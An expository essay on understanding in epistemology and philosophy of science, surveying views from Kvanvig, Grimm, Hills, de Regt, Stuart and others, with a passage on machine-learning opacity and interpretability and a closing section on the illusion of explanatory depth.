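# Understanding as a Mental State and as a Cognitive Achievement

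## What understanding is, and how the state differs from the achievement

A person has understanding when she sees why something is the case, or how the parts of a subject fit together. Understanding is a topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge, and in the philosophy of science. Philosophers disagree about what it requires. Many say that the person must grasp connections, which means more than accepting a statement. Some also require that what she grasps be true, or that she not have come by it through luck. A further and much disputed proposal is that her beliefs must be coherent, meaning that they are consistent with one another and that some of them support or explain others. The same conditions matter to engineers who want to explain what a machine-learning model does, because they need a standard for whether an explanation has given anyone an understanding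 of it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* begins with a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook. She knows a lot but seems to understand very little. If the subject is thermodynamics, she can state that heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its pressure, but she has no memorized answer for what would happen if one wall could slide. Her beliefs about gases may all be true, but she cannot connect them. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows hardly anything.

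### Three uses of the word

Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 book on the value of knowledge set many of the terms of the debate, distinguished three things that "understand" can express. The first two are understanding-that, as in "John understands that he needs to meet Harold at 2pm", and understanding-why, as in "she understands why the house burned down". The third is objectual understanding, where the verb's grammatical object is a subject matter or a system, as in "he understands thermodynamics". Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of what is understood in this third case as a structure whose parts depend on one another.

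The debate concerns understanding-why and objectual understanding. Epistemologists mostly leave aside understanding-that, because it seems to add little to knowing. Hannon points out in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* that "I understand that two plus two equals four" appears to express the same thought as "I know that two plus two equals four". Epistemologists also leave aside the understanding of words and sentences, which belongs to the philosophy of language.

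"Knowing why" and "understanding why" seem to differ in meaning. Someone can know why the tides rise, in the sense of having heard that the moon causes them, and still want to say that she does not understand why. According to a survey by Alison Hills that Hannon reports, French, German, Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish also have separate verbs for the two. Hannon treats this as only suggestive, which seems right, because a language can have two verbs for one state.

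### Knowledge and the Gettier case

Most of the conditions that philosophers propose for understanding were first proposed as conditions for knowledge. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains each condition. Knowledge is factive, which means that only truths can be known. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. Nor can anybody know what she does not believe. Justification is required to exclude guesses. If William is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but he did not know. The entry adds that the "traditional" label is partly a convenient fiction, since the people who spelled out the analysis in the twentieth century were mainly its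 critics.

In 1963, Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* raised a lasting objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, because the company's president told him so, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, since its truth depends on the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted. A Gettier case is one in which a person has a justified belief that is true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described one around 770, in which a traveller sees a mirage, walks towards it, and happens to find real water under a rock at the same spot.

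Reductionists, as Hannon calls them, think understanding is a kind of knowledge. On a version that goes back to Aristotle, to understand why my eyes are watering is to know that they are watering because I am chopping onions. On this view, a person who understands something accepts a representation of it, which corresponds to belief, and can give reasons for that representation, which corresponds to justification. If the representation is wrong, she does not understand, which corresponds to truth. Kareem Khalifa is a reductionist, while Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin are not, and critics have challenged each of the three parallels. The memorizing student is a difficult case for reductionists, since her textbook presumably explained why many things happen and she may know all of those explanations. They have to say either that she understands a little after all or that she lacks some further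 knowledge.

### Why epistemology came back to understanding

Interest in understanding is in one way very old. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, notes that several scholars would translate the Greek *episteme*, from which epistemology takes its name, as something closer to "understanding" than to "knowledge". Modern epistemologists nevertheless wrote mostly about knowledge, and often about isolated bits of it, such as knowing that one has two hands. In the philosophy of science, Carl Hempel kept understanding at a distance because he associated it with a subjective feeling. This changed around the end of the twentieth century. Elgin argued that science and art often aim at understanding, and that a theory concerned only with knowledge cannot make sense of what they accomplish. Linda Zagzebski, starting from the study of intellectual virtues, argued that if a virtue is an excellence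 of mind, it is one-sided to attend to knowledge and neglect understanding and wisdom, which people also prize. Kvanvig argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification.

### What one understands, and by means of what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) organizes the literature around three questions: what the object of understanding is, what the mind does when it understands, and what relation must hold between the mind and the object for the result to count as understanding. In the traditional analysis of knowledge, the corresponding answers are a true proposition, belief, and justification. Philosophers dispute all three answers for understanding. Suppose a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The object of the owner's understanding might be the wiring's causing the fire, or it might be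 a link between two of her beliefs. She might only need to believe that the wiring caused the fire, or she might need to be able to work out what would have happened if an electrician had replaced the wiring. The relation might only require her to get the cause right, or it might also matter how she came to get it right.

The entry uses a distinction from Jaegwon Kim's *Explanatory knowledge and metaphysical dependence* (1994) to discuss what a person grasps when she understands something. When a metal bar begins to rust, Hempel would explain the rust by deriving a sentence that describes it from sentences about the moisture in the air and the make-up of the bar, together with a general law that links these to rusting. On this view, which Kim calls explanatory internalism, a person who understands the rust sees that the conclusion follows, which is a relation among statements she accepts.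 An explanatory externalist holds that she grasps the rust's dependence on the moisture, which would exist whether or not anybody had beliefs about it.

An inference can be valid even when a premise is false, so an internalist who wants understanding to fit the world must add truth as a separate requirement. An externalist does not need to, because nobody can grasp a dependence that does not exist. Coherence is also a relation among the contents of beliefs, so the encyclopedia counts as internalist any view that takes coherence to be what a person grasps. It cites Kvanvig's talk of connections between "various pieces of information" as an example.

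In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, Grimm (2006) reports a tempting argument for internalism. If understanding is a matter of seeing how pieces of information fit together, then the connection one sees is surely internal, because the pieces of information are internal.

John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle, the representation through which a person understands the object, suggests a reply. A good map of Midtown Manhattan lets its reader grasp how the streets and landmarks are arranged. Midtown is the object of her understanding, and the map is the vehicle. She could instead make the map her object by studying its colours and typefaces, but people seldom read maps that way. Similarly, a driver who glances at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel, not the gauge. A person might likewise grasp connections in the world by attending to connections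 among her beliefs. Michael Strevens holds a mixed view of this kind. On his view, the right sort of deductive argument mirrors a causal process, so someone who sees why the conclusion follows can thereby grasp how the cause produces its effect.

Greco's distinction also clarifies the question about coherence. Someone can deny that coherence is what we understand and still think that our beliefs must cohere to serve as a decent map. That second claim needs its own argument, since people regularly find the right street using city maps with inconsistent conventions.

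### A state of mind and a success

Angela Potochnik writes in *Idealization and Many Aims* that understanding "is both an epistemic achievement and a cognitive state". The achievement requires the right relation to the thing understood, while the state requires the right relation to the person who understands. She explains both requirements in terms of causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another. The phenomenon must embody the pattern, and the pattern must bear on what the person wants to know.

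The claim goes back to her 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*. In *Idealizations in Science and Interventionist Causation*, a review of the book, Danne (2018) explains the cognitive side by a contrast with truth. Unlike truth, understanding depends on the psychological states of whoever has it. If a coin lands heads in an empty room, it is true that it landed heads, but nobody understands anything about the toss until somebody has thought about it.

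The state and the achievement can each be present without the other. Suppose a man believes that an arsonist burned down his house, when the wiring caused the fire. His story may be detailed and orderly, and may explain the timing and the smell of petrol from the garage. He may draw inferences from it as readily as an investigator would from the correct account. But he still does not understand why his house burned down. Grimm has used the label "subjective understanding" for a grasp of how propositions interlink that does not depend on their truth, and Wayne Riggs calls much the same thing intelligibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this should be called "understanding" at all, any more than a false belief that feels like knowledge should be called "knowledge". Ordinary speech partly supports this doubt. A student who gets a bad grade takes back her earlier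 claim by saying "I thought I understood this subject", rather than saying that she understood it and was wrong.

The opposite case is an investigator's accurate report that sits unread in a drawer. It can help someone understand the fire, but it isn't part of any understanding until someone takes it in. The memorizing student's case is closer to this one than to that of the man with the arson story, because her sentences match the world but she lacks the mental part of understanding.

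Writers use "achievement" for different things. It can suggest an event, the moment when a person comes to understand. Lynch, in *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, distinguishes that act from the lasting state, which a person can be in while thinking of something else. Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, reserves the term "achievement-understanding" for the event, though he is writing only about language. For Potochnik, the achievement is standing in the right relation to the thing understood, and that relation can last for years.

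Duncan Pritchard means something more demanding by "achievement". In the basic version of the idea, as Whiting puts it in *Epistemic value and achievement*, achievements are "successes that are because of ability". One owner of the burned house might trace the fire to the wiring herself, from the scorch marks and the fuse box, while a second owner listens to a fire officer explain it and ends up able to answer all the same questions. Both have succeeded in forming an accurate view of the fire. Whether both have an achievement in Pritchard's sense depends on how much of the second owner's success is his own doing and how much is the officer's.

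Confusing these senses makes compatible claims seem to conflict. *Do we deserve credit for everything we understand* argues that people depend on one another for understanding much as they do for knowledge, so understanding is not always an achievement to credit mainly to the person who has it. This doesn't contradict Potochnik's claim, because whether understanding fits the world is a separate question from who deserves credit for it. The dispute over coherence is about the state of mind and its fit with the world, and readers can follow most of it without deciding who deserves credit.

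### Models that their makers did not write

The distinction has a practical use in machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, called neurons, that typically sit in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, adjusting the weights to shrink the error, and repeating. The designers choose the arrangement of units, the examples and the algorithm, but not the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

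This is how the makers of a network can have every number in it and still lack an account of its behaviour. Stein and Raidl use prediction opacity for not knowing which patterns in the world the finished function encodes, and learning opacity for not understanding how training produced it. They point out that designers with full access to the training process may still not understand how the network learns. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that there is no systematic mathematical account of how large networks form internal concepts.

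An explanation of a network ought to fill that gap for somebody. One approach, mechanistic interpretability, is to look inside the trained network for what *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as "features, circuits, and learned algorithms". In Greco's terms, the explanation is a vehicle and the network is the object. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the established sciences often expect explanations to be both accurate and intelligible, which correspond to the two sides of understanding. A printout of all the weights is perfectly accurate but unintelligible, so its reader is like the student who memorized the textbook. Someone who reads a simple story about what the network is "looking for" may follow it easily and still be wrong about the network, like the man who blames the arsonist.

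## What the mind does when it grasps something

A person can follow every word of an accurate explanation and still not see why the thing happens. Belkoniene, in *Rational Understanding*, imagines a physicist telling someone that water freezes because, below a certain temperature, its molecules move slowly enough to hook onto one another and form a crystal. The listener trusts the physicist, and most people would agree that she now knows why water freezes. But she may have no idea what the molecules' speed has to do with their hooking together. Philosophers tend to say that she has not "grasped" the explanation. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that writers who use this metaphor mostly leave readers to imagine what it involves.

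Sometimes a person only lacks a link between things she already knows. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a father who knows that his son has hives and trouble breathing and has just eaten peanuts, but does not identify the peanuts as the cause. It would help him to know that his son is having the reaction because he ate peanuts. Many philosophers have thought that understanding why something is so is just knowing a "because" statement like this one. But Belkoniene's listener has such a statement, and something still seems to be missing. The question is what understanding contains beyond assent, the mental "yes" that a believer gives to a statement.

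### Following the arrows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding reproduces a diagram from work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues. Six letters stand for variables, which are things that can take different values. An arrow from Z to S means that changes in Z bring about changes in S. Further arrows run from S to R, from S to X, from X to W, and from Y to both S and X. The letters are abstract, so suppose that they describe the water supply of a garden:

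- Z is whether the main valve is open.
- S is whether the garden pipe has water in it.
- R is whether the pond fills.
- X is whether the sprinkler runs.
- W is whether the lawn gets wet.
- Y is whether it is freezing, since frost can block the pipe and can also jam the sprinkler.

Someone who only accepts the arrows can recite them. If asked what the sprinkler depends on, she will correctly name the pipe and the frost. But she may not be able to say what will happen to the pond when the gardener closes the valve, because no arrow runs directly from the valve to the pond.

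Someone who can vary a node and follow the effects will work out that closing the valve empties the pipe, so the pond stops filling, the sprinkler stops, and the lawn stays dry. She can also tell that if the gardener unscrews the sprinkler head, the lawn dries out but the pond keeps filling, because no arrow runs from the sprinkler back to the pipe. Merely noticing that the sprinkler is off, by contrast, is some evidence that the pipe is empty and so that the pond isn't filling. If a neighbour keeps the pipe full with a hose, closing the valve no longer affects the pond or the lawn. If it freezes while a heating cable keeps the pipe clear, the pond fills but the sprinkler stays jammed, because the frost also acts on the sprinkler directly.

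These two people differ partly in the information they have. The arrows show that frost affects the sprinkler, but not that it jams the sprinkler however much water is in the pipe. Grimm thinks they also differ in how their minds take up the map. He calls such maps "mobile" because their variables can take on new values, and he argues that a mind that takes one up properly must be mobile too, in that it must anticipate how changing one variable will, or won't, alter the others.

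A sceptic might give the reciter the missing answers as further statements, such as "if the valve were closed, the pond would not fill". She could then answer the question about the valve, but she would need another statement for the neighbour's hose and another for the heating cable. Philosophers who identify grasping with an ability think she would still lack something however many statements she was given, while their critics think the ability is just knowing enough.

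### Seeing a dependence

Grimm supports the ability view by a comparison with arithmetic. Suppose I learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. I now know a necessary truth, but I know it on trust. Being told that the sum is *necessarily* 293 doesn't help, because I can take that on trust too. I still don't see that the sum of these two numbers could not have been anything else. Grimm follows Laurence BonJour in holding that one first sees a relation and then believes the matching statement. BonJour credits the point to Paul Boghossian, who drew it from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise can accept every premise of an argument without seeing that the conclusion follows, and accepting more premises would not make him see it.

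Grimm thinks the same holds for causes. In a case adapted from Duncan Pritchard, a fire chief tells a young boy that his house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy does not understand why the house burned down if he merely accepts this, but he does if he sees that, other things being equal, the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound. Grimm can therefore keep the old idea that understanding is knowledge of causes, but he takes this to be knowledge of a dependence, not assent to a statement. He uses "cause" broadly enough to include dependences in which nothing pushes or pulls anything, as when a painting's beauty depends on its colour composition.

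Pritchard would object that the boy has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm replies that the boy can still have some understanding, though less than someone who knows how. I understand why my eyes water when I chop onions, even if I know nothing about the sulphur compounds involved. A chemist understands it better, and can tell that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, while an onion bred without them would not. If my ignorance of the chemistry meant that I had no understanding at all, the chemist's ignorance of some deeper physics would seem to mean that she had none either.

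I think this reply succeeds, but it makes grasping easy, since the boy qualifies on the basis of a single "what if" question. Grimm even suspects that nobody can genuinely accept a "because" statement without seeing that much, and that a child who didn't see it would only be parroting the words. If he is right, Belkoniene's listener has probably already grasped a little, and the physicist has simply grasped much more.

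Grimm also concedes, in a note, that this power is fallible. People can seem to see dependences that do not exist, so it might be better to describe the object of understanding as a mental model of the relations a person believes hold. The man who wrongly blames an arsonist can also vary his model, and in it the house would still be standing without the arsonist. So the ability belongs to the cognitive state, and having it does not guarantee the epistemic achievement.

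### Using a reason

Alison Hills sets a more demanding standard, which she calls cognitive control. Her example is moral. Someone believes that giving money to charity is right, on the ground that we owe assistance to the very needy. She could have accepted this on another person's word, with only a dim sense of how the two halves of the sentence are related. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes Hills's conditions in full. The person must believe that giving is right and that this is the reason. In suitable circumstances, she must also be able to:

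1. follow someone else's explanation of why giving is right;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that giving is right from the information that we owe assistance to the very needy;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, for instance that it is right to take in a family because we owe shelter to people who have lost their homes;
5. supply the right reason when she is told that giving is right;
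6. supply the right reason when she is told something similar, for instance that it is right to volunteer at a food bank.

The abilities that concern similar cases matter most, because a diligent student could largely display the others by rehearsing one short speech. In another of Hills's examples, someone accepts on authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming methods, but has no answer when asked about fish or about animals reared in better conditions. The list doesn't specify how similar the new case has to be, so different people can apply the standard strictly or leniently.

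Unlike Grimm, Hills requires an explanation in words. A car mechanic might be able to predict the effect of loosening any part of an engine but be hopeless at explaining it. Grimm can say that the mechanic understands the engine, because he allows for inarticulate understanding. Hills's list, read literally, implies that the mechanic doesn't understand it. I find Grimm's verdict more natural here, since the mechanic's trouble seems to be with talking.

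### Representations and theories one can work with

A gardener can work out what frost will do by changing the garden in her head, without touching the real one. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) bases a general account of understanding on this ability. On this account, to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can manipulate, and practical effects determine which representations count. The manipulation need only be mental, so a paralysed engineer can understand an engine as well as anyone.

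Wilkenfeld's later paper, *Understanding as Compression*, describes good representations in more detail. On this view, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. For example, someone who knows that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1 doesn't need to memorize the digits. Similarly, a student who has just crammed for a logic exam may have memorized a proof of twenty or thirty steps that her teacher could not recite, but the teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts, rules and rules of thumb. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorized an entire proof that a logical system was sound, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle.

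Wilkenfeld admits that not every way of saving space improves understanding. A person might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, learn a quick rule for that run, and memorize the rest by rote, without understanding the proof any better. He answers that his account concerns compression that people would find useful for reconstructing things, and that people rarely encode proofs as this person does. This may be true, but the account then relies on usefulness to explain part of what compression was supposed to explain.

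The philosopher of science Henk de Regt instead locates the ability in a scientist's use of a theory. As Stuart summarizes the view in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, a scientist understands a phenomenon if and only if she has an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, is internally consistent, and fits the observations. A theory is intelligible to a scientist when its qualities make it easy for her to use, above all for building models. In earlier work, de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed testing intelligibility by whether she can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

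A physicist thinks of the gas in a container as molecules that move faster when heated, and so strike the walls harder and more often. She can tell without calculating that a wall free to slide would move outwards. A student who has only memorized a thermodynamics textbook can state the same theory but cannot see this without calculating. By De Regt's standard, the theory is intelligible to the physicist but not to the student. The standard is therefore relative to the scientist's training in a way that Grimm's is not.

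### Abilities or skills

On Michael Strevens's recent account, as Stuart reports it, to grasp a property is to have "a great proficiency in tasks related to that property". This makes the metaphor of grasping less mysterious, because we can check whether a person is good at a task.

Stuart thinks "ability" is too broad a term for what understanding requires. Seeing what is in front of you is an ability, but people with 20/20 vision do not understand more than people with slightly worse eyes. They only have more details available. A radiologist's ability to find a tumour in an X-ray is different because she learned it, it is specific to a task, and she has some control over how she scans and judges the image. Stuart calls abilities of this kind skills. He says a person has "pragmatic understanding" of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for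 her goals, and deserves credit for having gained them. He argues that understanding-why and objectual understanding often depend on such skills, since nobody is born able to use concepts like enthalpy.

John Bengson holds that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method, in which one appreciates how each step leads to the next. Stuart objects that this kind of skill often comes before a grasp of the method. He cites Luana Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, in which researchers often developed their skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit.

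The credit requirement seems to me the weakest part of Stuart's account. Linda Zagzebski points out that some understanding is very easy, such as understanding a stop sign. Stuart replies that this may be a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise. But once he allows that kind, praise no longer looks essential to the mental state. Two radiologists could scan an X-ray in exactly the same way today even if one had trained for years and the other had learned effortlessly. The credit each deserves depends on how they learned, but we want to know what is going on in their minds now.

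### Whether grasping is anything special

Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities but denies that this sets it apart from ordinary knowledge. To know that a traffic light is red, I must be able to get its colour right, which means I would also have got it right in similar circumstances. Nobody concludes from this that I know something other than a plain statement. Sullivan applies the same reasoning to the abilities on Hills's list. Following an explanation requires the ability to comprehend sentences, but so does learning from what other people say. Another ability on the list is drawing conclusions about similar cases. Suppose a homeowner knows that old 9-volt batteries started a fire. Knowledge has to hold up when conditions differ slightly, so he should also be able to conclude that AA batteries would not have started it.

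Morita replies that Sullivan confuses the abilities people use to get knowledge with the abilities they gain by understanding. In his example, Alice reads in a reliable textbook that the ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid and that this makes it polar, meaning its electric charge is unevenly spread. She uses an ability when she judges that the textbook is reliable, and so comes to know that the shape causes the polarity. But she cannot infer the polarity from the shape. When the same textbook tells her that the water molecule is bent, it may not occur to her that water is polar too.

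In a related argument, Xingming Hu considers a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it. Hu thinks she doesn't know that the push moved the car if she has no idea what would have happened without the push. Morita agrees, but thinks this is because the child must understand the concept of causation before she can know anything about causes.

Morita's example shows that someone can know a single cause without being able to handle similar cases, but it doesn't show that this ability is unusual. To infer a molecule's polarity from its bent shape, Alice needs some general facts about how charge is distributed and some ordinary reasoning. Kareem Khalifa, whose account models understanding on scientific knowledge of explanations, calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial". Scientists already use them when they test explanations and discard the bad ones. He also requires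 people to possess the concepts in an explanation, which means being able to use them correctly. People can do this more or less well, so a person can improve her grasp by learning to use the same concept in more inferences.

Paulina Sliwa goes further and attributes the whole difference in understanding to how much each person knows. An electrician understands the house fire better than the boy does because she also knows how wires can be faulty and why houses burn. *Is Understanding Reducible?* objects that some of what contributes to understanding falls short of knowledge. A historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed rests on a vast number of beliefs and assumptions, some drawn from testimony of mixed reliability, and it is doubtful that she knows them all.

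The same paper separates questions that people in this debate tend to conflate. Someone can hold that understanding consists of abilities and also that it is nothing more than knowledge, as long as she thinks the abilities depend on what the person knows. So Hills could be right about what people who understand can do, while Sullivan is right that no new mental power is involved. I think the arguments roughly support this combination. Belkoniene takes a similar position, treating grasping as a specific kind of inferential knowledge, which he compares to practical knowledge.

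### An agent who knows everything and does nothing

A thought experiment by Christoph Kelp challenges every account on which understanding requires manipulating representations. He imagines an agent who knows everything about some subject, including what depends on what, but is completely passive. She never draws an inference or varies anything in her head. It would be odd to deny that she understands the subject, because she has nothing left to find out. If she does understand it, understanding does not require manipulation.

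A manipulationist can answer that having an ability is different from using it. A logician still understands logic while she is asleep. If Kelp's agent could vary the map of the garden but never bothers to, she is not a counterexample, so we have to suppose that she can't. If we then ask her what will happen to the pond if it freezes while a heating cable keeps the pipe clear, she has the answer without working it out, because she knows everything. The manipulationist might insist that she is like the memorizing student with an endless textbook. This is hard to defend, though, because the student's lack of understanding was exposed by a question that her textbook had left out, and there are no such questions for an omniscient agent.

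A better reply draws on Kelp's own view of understanding. He requires knowledge to be well connected, because someone might know a great deal and be unable to connect it or draw on it all at once. The passive agent therefore fails Kelp's test too, unless she can bring two pieces of her knowledge together. In that case she has at least one ability of the sort manipulationists care about, though it falls short of being able to vary a map.

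The compression account has a worse problem. It implies that, of two omniscient agents, the one who stores her knowledge more compactly understands better, but it isn't obvious that the other is missing anything. I think manipulation is a poor definition of understanding if it has to cover every possible mind. It suits people better, because nobody has memorized the answer to every question about even a garden, so people who can deal with a new question have usually worked it out.

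### What would show that someone has grasped something

Suppose an examiner wants to test whether a trainee understands the garden's water supply. On Grimm's account, the examiner should ask "what if" questions, and the more of them the trainee gets right, the more she understands. Hills would also want her to explain the supply in her own words, and might ask her why the pond in a neighbour's garden is dry. On Wilkenfeld's later account, a revealing test is to let her forget part of what she learned and see whether she can rebuild it. De Regt would look for rough predictions made without figures and a sketch of how a new branch of the pipe would behave. Strevens would accept proficiency across many related tasks. Stuart would want to see her cope when conditions change, and would also need to know how she acquired the skill.

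Sullivan and Khalifa could use most of these tests too, but would interpret the results differently. To them, a wrong answer suggests that the trainee lacks some knowledge or hasn't mastered a concept. Kelp would care about how much she knows and how well connected that knowledge is, and would not mark her down for having an answer ready instead of working it out.

A trainee with a long enough crib sheet could pass any test whose questions were published in advance. Questions that nobody has prepared for make a better test, but even these only show what the trainee can do. Stuart raises this worry about a test that de Regt and three colleagues designed for both people and AI systems. The test grades an agent on whether it has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, can produce consistent explanations that fit the observations, and can draw a broad range of correct conclusions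 about what would have happened under different conditions. Stuart doubts that behaviour can establish what an AI system represents, or whether it represents the phenomenon at all.

Stuart also holds that current AI systems cannot have pragmatic understanding, however well they perform, because they are not responsible for what they do. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without being aware of what a protein is. Stuart grants that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be responsible. On the other ability accounts, an AI system's success on unfamiliar questions would be evidence of at least some of the abilities associated with grasping.

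## The feeling of understanding and how it misleads

A man who blames an arsonist for an electrical fire may feel just as satisfied as the investigator who finds the real cause. Carl Hempel was wary of understanding partly because bad explanations can also produce a sense of familiarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warned that an explanation may resolve a questioner's perplexity and still be inadequate for science, which needs accounts that observation can test. The encyclopedia cites conspiracy theorists as people who get a rich sense of understanding from poor explanations. An accurate explanation can also leave its audience unsatisfied.

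In 2002, J. D. Trout argued that the feeling of understanding is unreliable because it comes partly from overconfidence and partly from hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. For example, someone who reads why a bank failed may find the failure obvious, although the same facts would not have led her to predict it a month earlier. Grimm reads Trout as holding that understanding is only a subjective feeling, not an epistemic good.

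That conclusion doesn't follow from the biases alone. Michael Friedman had already pointed out that knowledge also has a psychological element, since it requires belief, and few people infer that knowledge is subjective. Henk de Regt separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient. The man with the arson story feels that he understands but doesn't. A nervous student might understand a subject well enough to answer every question an examiner can devise, yet still be convinced that she doesn't understand it.

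The feeling could still be good evidence of understanding. Drivers sensibly rely on a fuel gauge that is usually accurate, even though the gauge is not fuel and the car can run without it. So we need to know how closely the feeling tracks understanding, and whether a person can check this by reflection.

### Can people tell from the inside?

Linda Zagzebski thinks that understanding is transparent, meaning that a person who understands is directly aware of what she understands. A person may know something without knowing that she knows it, but, in Zagzebski's words, "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". She suggests that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than almost any other state of mind.

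Grimm grants that people who understand something can usually say what makes them think so, and that our understanding of concepts may really be transparent. But he objects that our understanding of the natural world is not. Suppose you find your refrigerator dark and warm inside, and then notice that it is unplugged. You think you understand why it stopped working. But perhaps it broke down because of a short circuit, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. In that case you are wrong about the cause, and you could not discover this by examining your own mind.

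A defender might say that you still understand that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm answers that this, too, is a claim about how the world works, which reflection alone cannot confirm. Zagzebski also suggests that the practices we belong to help us find and correct such mistakes. Grimm notes that astrology is also a practice, and that its explanations may seem just as good to its practitioners as those of science.

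The refrigerator case shows that a person can seem to understand without understanding. This does not directly refute Zagzebski's claim, which is that nobody understands without being aware of it. But if you had been right about the plug, everything would have seemed the same to you, so even when you do understand, reflection doesn't enable you to rule out that you only seem to. Zagzebski could reply that you can be aware of a state without being able to rule out every other state that would seem the same. But then transparency would not justify the special confidence that she offers to people with sceptical doubts.

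Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, argues that reflection cannot establish that a person's picture of the world is accurate or that she reached it in a reliable way, both of which he thinks understanding requires. Suppose a doctor infers from hospital records that a drug helps patients recover. She may be able to tell by reflection that representative records would support her inference, but not that her records are representative. If other doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with mild cases, it could look helpful overall even though it made recovery less likely in both mild and severe cases.

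Duncan Pritchard defends a weaker kind of transparency. He accepts that understanding depends partly on the world, but thinks a person who understands must have grounds she can find by reflection. People who sort chicks by sex often cannot say how they do it, yet many philosophers are willing to say these sorters know which chicks are male. It seems odder to say that someone understands how the US House of Representatives works but cannot say anything about it.

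Grimm counters with research on infants and animals. In experiments by Susan Carey and colleagues, infants between seven and ten months old saw a bean bag fly out from behind a screen. They looked longer when the experimenters removed the screen and nobody was there, as if they had expected a thrower. Alison Gopnik gave children as young as two or three a machine that played music when certain blocks sat on it, and the children worked out which blocks set it off. New Caledonian crows became warier when a stick moved with no human around to move it. Grimm concludes that young children and animals understand some causes, although they apparently cannot reflect on their grounds.

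The looking times are the weaker evidence, because they suggest that the infants expected a person but do not show that they could work out what would happen if something changed. Gopnik's children come closer to showing this, because they used what they had learned to make the machine play. A defender of Pritchard could reserve the word "understanding" for adults who can give reasons. Grimm answers that reflection would then be the impressive part, and that reflection can accompany ordinary knowledge too.

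### Making sense without being right

The refrigerator case also shows why Wayne Riggs's notion of intelligibility, which does not require truth, is useful. The unplugged cord makes the unlit bulb and the warm shelves intelligible to you. Your explanation is wrong, but this intelligibility is still more than a feeling, because you can draw conclusions from the explanation, such as that the milk would still be cold if nobody had touched the plug.

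A person can also have the feeling without having any such story. She may be sure that she could explain how a zipper works but find, when she tries, that she has very little to say, which shows that she was mistaken about her own mind. The refrigerator's owner, by contrast, could give a full explanation, and giving it would only make her more confident. So asking people for explanations should expose mistakes like the one about the zipper but not mistakes like the one about the refrigerator.

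### Zippers, helicopters and crossbows

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, two psychologists at Yale, studied the first kind of mistake in a 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. The researchers taught participants to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The examples concerned a crossbow.
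2. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, saying how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil then repeated the test with other kinds of knowledge, including facts such as the names of capital cities, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. These ratings fell much less or not at all. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, likewise report no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and stories. This contrast counts against general boastfulness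 as the explanation, since boastfulness would inflate every rating. People seem to be especially bad at judging how well they grasp the way one thing causes another, and many philosophers think understanding consists in that grasp.

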